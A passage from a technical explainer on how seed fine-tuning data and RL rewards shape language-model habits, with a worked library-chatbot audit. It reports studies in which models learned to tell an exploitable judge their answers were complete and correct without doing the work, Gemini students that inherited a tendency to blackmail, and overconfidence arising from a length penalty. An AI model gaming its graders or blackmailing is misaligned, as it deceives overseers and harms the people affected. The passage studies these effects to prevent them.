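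Removing the reward for a habit should therefore stop most of its growth, but SFT can preserve its existing share for many generations. In one of Roe and colleagues' settings, a trait lasted at least 20 rounds. OpenAI therefore had good reason to filter its data as well as its rewards. But a word filter catches only the words someone has thought of, and it can discard good examples, since most mentions of frogs in OpenAI's data were legitimate.

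Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that shows the habit. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps the habit's share from rising:

$$\lambda=\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers with and without the habit. For the library's phrase at β = 0.1, λ is about 0.17, which holds the phrase at a third of answers. But answer A then earns less than B, although it is better, and the average quality at the optimum falls from 8.5 to 8.1.

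Hahm and colleagues found a similar trade-off. With two methods for making reward models more robust, the word "AI" appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers under PPO, but the resulting models had win rates of only 64% and 70% against the starting model. Another method achieved a win rate of more than 90%, but the word appeared in every answer.

The library could avoid this loss if its model learned to write answer A without the sign-off. This requires a reward model that scores the content and the phrase separately, which it can learn to do from pairs of answers that differ only in the phrase. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature loses, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses carefully chosen ties. Hahm and colleagues' result with unbiased reward models suggests that the policy also needs coverage of good answers without the phrase.

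Suppressing one habit can encourage another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty to the reward while training a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident, and it got more open-ended factual questions wrong. Neither side effect occurred when they ran RL without the penalty. They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing reward biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend measuring several features in the trained model's own answers, since tests on a fixed set of answers can miss the substitution.

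If a habit is welcome in one setting, a developer may only need to confine it to that setting. Zhao, Wu and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour when it had no system prompt. The models still mentioned goblins in 61–64% of answers under the training prompt, but in only 5–6% elsewhere. Mixing in the original model's own answers to prompts without a system prompt worked equally well. Either method might have let OpenAI confine the goblin habit to the Nerdy personality, provided the default model didn't already have it, since both methods preserve the original model's behaviour.

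## Building and repairing seed data

A developer can counter a skew through the reward or the KL penalty, but preventing or repairing it in the seed data is often simpler. This involves choosing the examples, deciding how long to train on them and perhaps weighting some more heavily than others. Researchers have mostly judged these choices by accuracy after RL, so we often have to infer how they affect the model's habits.

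### Which examples to include

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) show in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that fine-tuning a model on each of two seeds and keeping the seed that scores higher can pick the wrong one for RL. They trained hundreds of models on mathematics, first by SFT on stronger models' solutions and then by GRPO without a KL penalty. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

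Repeated examples are one reason a higher score after SFT may not lead to a higher score after RL. On MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, Llama models did better after SFT if they had trained on fewer examples for more passes, in some cases with a higher learning rate. In one comparison, a model trained on varied examples without repetition scored 5 points lower than a model trained with repetition after SFT, but 5.94 points higher after RL. For the same amount of SFT, though, two passes over half the examples usually led to a better result after RL than one pass over all of them. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the score after SFT kept rising for four passes, while the score after RL stopped improving after two.

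Short solutions also produced misleading SFT scores. They resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly, and its SFT score rises faster than with a random selection. After RL, however, the models trained on the shortest solutions finished well behind. For Qwen3-4B-Base, every seed raised the SFT score, but only the longest solutions, alone or mixed with the shortest, improved the result after RL. The other seeds made it worse.

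Pass@64 after SFT was a better predictor. When the seeds differed in their examples, its rank correlation with the final score was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with about 0.7 for pass@1. This makes sense if RL mostly needs coverage, since pass@64 counts problems that the model solves only occasionally. Pass@64 doesn't measure reward-neutral habits, though.

Filtering seed data for better answers may matter less than expected. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write eight answers to each of 4,500 health questions. They built one seed from the four highest-scoring answers to each question and another from the four lowest. Models trained on the higher-scoring answers had a small advantage at first, but after 300 steps of RL the two groups had similar average scores.

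Adding a behaviour that RL can use may help more. In *Behavior Injection*, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) add chosen behaviours to the SFT data before RL. According to Kang and colleagues' summary, training on these exploratory examples lowered the score after SFT but raised it after RL.

### How long to train

SFT loss is lowest when the model shows each habit as often as the seed data does, so a longer warm start should reproduce a skew more closely. A shorter one preserves more of the starting model's habits, which may or may not be better.

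Several studies favour stopping SFT early when the goal is accuracy. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, find that the best-scoring SFT checkpoint is often not the best start for RL, because the model drifts too far from the base model even before it overfits. They recommend stopping when the variety of the model's answers peaks, and propose a loss that adapts token by token to limit the drift. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained models to navigate invented apps, starting RL after one to five passes over the SFT data. The one-pass model started with a lower reward but learned faster and ended highest. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that one-billion-parameter models gained less from RL the longer they had trained on the same examples.

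Ding and colleagues argue for longer warm starts. With their 889,000 mathematics examples, switching to RL early gave a projected ceiling of 80.7 points, and ten times as much SFT raised it to 84.0. These ceilings are extrapolated from curves fitted to the RL runs. The best time to switch was usually when the loss on held-out examples had levelled off, which they define as within 2% of its minimum. Going much further lowered the ceiling, which dropped quickly on a smaller set of easy problems once the held-out loss had risen by more than 10%. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), RL achieved little after 1,000 steps of SFT, much more after 2,000 and the most after about 3,000. Another 1,000 steps neither helped nor hurt, although the model had nearly memorized the data by then.

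The disagreement is probably due in part to the starting model. Ding and colleagues began with a pretrained model that had a lot to learn from the examples, and they suggest this is why long SFT didn't damage its performance on other subjects, unlike in some earlier work. The app-navigation study began with a model that had already been through post-training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues also used a model that was only pretrained, Qwen3-4B-Base, and its final score fell as they repeated the data. The number of different examples must matter too, since a model can train on 889,000 of them for a long time before it starts to memorize.

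Held-out loss is a sensible guide to when to stop training, but it can't reveal a skew in the seed data if the held-out examples come from that same data. A developer who wants lists in 30% of responses should build the held-out set with that proportion.

### Teaching without complete answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and a teacher supplies the target probabilities. This may avoid the choice between too little SFT and too much. Wang and colleagues used it as a warm start for RL on health and science questions, where a judge model scores each answer against a rubric of weighted criteria. They showed the rubric to the teacher but not to the student. For comparison, they ran SFT on complete answers that the same teacher wrote with the rubric in view.

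On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.602 after RL alone, 0.526 when SFT came first and 0.634 when distillation came first. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.583, 0.607 and 0.673 in the same three setups. More SFT before RL led to lower final scores for both models, but RL could still improve both models substantially after long distillation.

The distilled models also had higher entropy, but this may be more a sign of a good warm start than a cause of one. When Wang and colleagues raised the entropy of an SFT model by sampling its teacher's answers more randomly, the reward after 200 steps of RL was 0.709, against 0.711 with the usual answers and 0.776 with distillation. The higher entropy of distilled models may therefore not be a reason to stop SFT while answers are still varied. Distillation also gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, which may never appear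 in the teacher's answers.

In their result most relevant to skewed seeds, the SFT-trained model increasingly told the judge that its answers to science questions were correct, complete or in line with the rubric, often without giving the derivation the question asked for. After 600 steps of RL, a keyword search flagged such language in 75.2% of its answers and 1.7% of the distilled model's. When the judge was told to give no credit for such claims alone, the SFT-trained model's score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, and the distilled model's from 0.894 to 0.889.

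Both models trained against the same exploitable judge, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the teacher, which was told to maximize its rubric score, put some of these claims in its answers, and that RL reinforced them once the student had copied them. Counting such claims in the seed data would help test this. Removing the instruction didn't solve the problem, because the SFT-trained model then learned to write outlines of what an answer should discuss, and the judge gave those high scores too.

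### Weighting the examples

Another option is to keep all the examples but train less on some parts of them. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called PEAR, which gives less weight to parts of an example whose continuation the model would be unlikely to write itself, because RL will rarely produce those continuations.

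Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model and $\pi_T$ the teacher that wrote the example, which has $n$ tokens. PEAR multiplies the loss on token $t$ by

$$G_t=\gamma^{\,n-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{n}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_T(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})},$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.999. The product compares how likely the model and the teacher are to write the rest of the answer. Suppose the teacher follows a token with two others whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and the model gives them 0.1 and 0.2. The product is then 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03, so the model would learn very little from the first token.

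A product of ratios over thousands of tokens can become enormous or shrink to almost zero, so PEAR limits each ratio and the final weight. One unlikely token can reduce the weight by only about 8%, which leaves it at 0.85 in this example. The weight reaches its minimum only after a run of about 120 unlikely tokens.

After the same GRPO training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44% on mathematics if it had started with PEAR and 39% if it had started with ordinary SFT. For the eight-billion-parameter version, the averages were 41% and 36%. Weighting each token only by its own ratio, ignoring later tokens, gave 38% for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. PEAR's gains were larger on logic puzzles, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 38.3%, compared with 13.1% with ordinary SFT. PEAR needs the teacher's token probabilities, which closed models often don't provide, but estimates from a different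 Qwen3 model worked nearly as well.

Zhang and colleagues also question using pass@k to choose a warm start. Across 19 fine-tuned models, neither pass@1 nor pass@k for large $k$ reliably predicted how the models ranked after RL. They varied the SFT loss, whereas Kang and colleagues varied the examples and the number of passes over them, so pass@64 may work well for choosing data and training length but poorly for choosing a loss.

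None of these experiments measured habits, but the mathematics gives some idea of what to expect. In one version of PEAR, every token gets the same weight, the ratio for the whole answer. The examples were all correct, so with a reward $R$ of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the average update without any limits is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_T(y)}R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

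The right-hand side is a plain policy-gradient update, so fully weighted SFT would act like RL on the teacher's answers. It would tend to keep the model's own habits that don't affect reward rather than copy the teacher's. This is useful if the teacher has an unwanted catchphrase, but it is a drawback if the seed is supposed to teach something the model rarely does, because those examples would get almost no weight. The limits on the ratios let some of the teacher's habits through. So does the default version, which weights a token by what follows it rather than by the token's own likelihood, and therefore protects less against a skewed opening phrase.

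*GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) softens the SFT target instead. To set the target at each position, it takes the base model's probabilities, multiplies the one for the example's token by a constant, and rescales them all to sum to 1. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.1% with ordinary SFT. The SFT stage made six passes over 10,000 examples, and ordinary SFT may well overfit under those conditions.

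This also pulls the model's habits towards those of the base model. Suppose a single token decides between a list and prose, the base model chooses a list 30% of the time, and 80% of the seed examples are lists. With a multiplier of 20, the softened target averages about 72% lists. The correction is modest, and it goes in the right direction only if the base model's share of lists is closer than the seed's to the share the developer wants.

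### Traits inherited from a teacher

The natural repair for an unwanted trait in a finished model, retraining without the examples that show it, often fails for Gemini. Google DeepMind investigated why in the study described earlier, which trained Gemini 3 Flash on different teachers' answers to the same 10,000 Olmo prompts. Date confusion (doubting that the year is 2026) and blackmail depended mainly on which teacher wrote the answers, but negative emotion under repeated criticism did not.

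Gemini 3 Flash showed all three traits (date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion) after SFT on Gemini's own data, while Olmo 3 did not after SFT on its own data. When the data came from a single teacher (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1), teachers that showed more date confusion or blackmail had students that also showed more of it, though not to the same degree. Students were less confused about dates than their teachers on 800 requests to summarize documents from 2026, but they were more prone to blackmail. Negative emotion fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, so it probably comes from something specific to Gemini's prompts or the answers to them. Pretraining seems to contribute as well, since Olmo's base model showed less negative emotion after training on the same data.

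The researchers had started with seven explanations for why filtering fails. The table shows how each fares for date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | After the experiments |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter and generalize to stronger forms | Still possible |
| The model infers from the remaining examples a character that would have the trait | Still possible |
| SFT activates a Gemini character that the model learned in pretraining | Unlikely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
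| Subliminal learning, in which unrelated data carries a trait between models with the same initial weights | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different initial weights |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Ruled out, because different answers to the same prompts gave different results |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers | Ruled out for the same reason |
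| Pretraining fixes the trait whatever the SFT data | Ruled out, because other teachers' answers largely removed it |

The case against hidden transfer is weaker than it looks in the table. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that student models picked up political leanings from a teacher's answers to ordinary test questions, even when the teacher belonged to another model family. A trait can therefore spread without visible examples even when the teacher and student start from different weights.

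To narrow down the source, the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers. With a random mixture, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while blackmail appeared with fewer Gemini answers. They then selected groups of prompts by content. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts caused date confusion, and using Olmo's answers for only those prompts removed it. The same was true for blackmail with 540 prompts on which either model had role-played. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to role-play.

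Dropping the same prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect. Without them, the model has no example of how to handle a date, so it has to generalize from more than 9,000 other Gemini answers, which still push it towards the trait. A replacement shows the model what to do instead. The matched harmless requests in Xue and colleagues' refusal experiment worked similarly. Filtering can still help when the fault is in the examples themselves, as it did with Hu and colleagues' hasty tool calls.

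Blackmail was harder to trace to a specific part of the data mixture than date confusion was. Nearly every change to the mixture affected it, including using Gemini's answers for just 89 safety-dataset prompts that one of the models had refused. A developer searching only for examples of threats would have had no reason to check those prompts.

Olmo's low blackmail rate is weak evidence, because the model almost never noticed the opportunity. The results from Gemini 3 Flash are better evidence. After training on Olmo's data, Gemini noticed the opportunity slightly less often than after training on the other teachers' answers, and it was the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

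The study is informal and tested one student model with no RL afterwards. If later training leaves such traits roughly as they were after SFT, as it seems to have done for Gemini, replacing a few hundred answers could repair them with little effort. The replacements need checking too, since the model that wrote them may have its own habits.

### A worked audit

Suppose the library now has three branches. Visitors often ask "When do you close?" without naming a branch, and the model nearly always gives the hours for all three. The staff want it to respond to about 40% of these questions by asking which branch the visitor means. The figures that follow are invented.

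The staff first measure how often answers to ambiguous questions ask the visitor to clarify. In the seed data, 24 of 600 do (4%). The staff also sample 1,000 answers to new ambiguous questions from the SFT model, because RL will start from the model's behavior rather than the dataset's. Of these, 6% ask the visitor to clarify, with a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points.

Next they test whether the reward scores the two kinds of reply differently. For each of 800 ambiguous questions, they supply the opening words of each kind of reply, let the model finish, and score both with the reward they will use in RL. Replies that ask score 0.07 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.014. By the odds rule, RL with a KL coefficient of 0.05 would multiply the odds of asking by $e^{0.07/0.05}$, or about 4.1, raising the share from 6% to 21%. Allowing two standard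 errors either way gives a range of 13% to 31%, so RL should help but will probably fall short of 40%.

Then the staff check coverage. If the model asked a clarifying question 6% of the time on every prompt, 63% of groups of sixteen rollouts would include one. But the model could also average 6% by asking 60% of the time on one prompt in ten and never on the rest, and then only about 10% of groups would include one. So the staff sample 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and find at least one good clarifying question for 150 of them. Most of the other 50 are about booking rooms, where RL would have almost nothing to reinforce.

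To see what the seed contributes, they build a second one. They rewrite 216 of the answers, including many about room bookings, so that 240 of the 600 (40%) ask. They keep the same prompts, and they keep the answers similar in length and quality so that asking doesn't become a marker of better answers. They run the same RL three times on each model, using a mixture of ambiguous and clear questions, and the table gives the averages.

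| | Original seed | Rewritten seed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks on ambiguous questions, after SFT | 6% | 38% |
| Asks on ambiguous questions, after RL | 20% | 70% |
| Asks on clear questions, after RL | 1% | 9% |
| Average reward on all test questions | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The two models look equal on reward alone. If one test question in ten is ambiguous, a 50-percentage-point difference in how often the model asks a clarifying question changes the average reward by only about 0.0035. But visitors would notice the difference immediately, especially the 9% who asked a clear question and got another question back.

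The odds of asking were 9.6 times as high in the second model as in the first before RL, and 9.3 times as high afterwards. RL pushed both models towards asking but hardly reduced the effect of the seed data. A ratio close to 1 after RL would have meant that the seed data no longer mattered, and a ratio much higher than before RL would have suggested crowding out.

The rewritten seed had the share of clarifying answers that the staff wanted in the finished model, and the model overshot because the reward favours asking. To finish at 40%, the model should start RL at about 14%, since multiplying those odds by 4.1 gives the odds for 40%, so the seed needs roughly 84 clarifying answers instead of 240. The staff would still have to run RL from this third seed and count again, because the odds rule describes an optimum that a real run may not reach.
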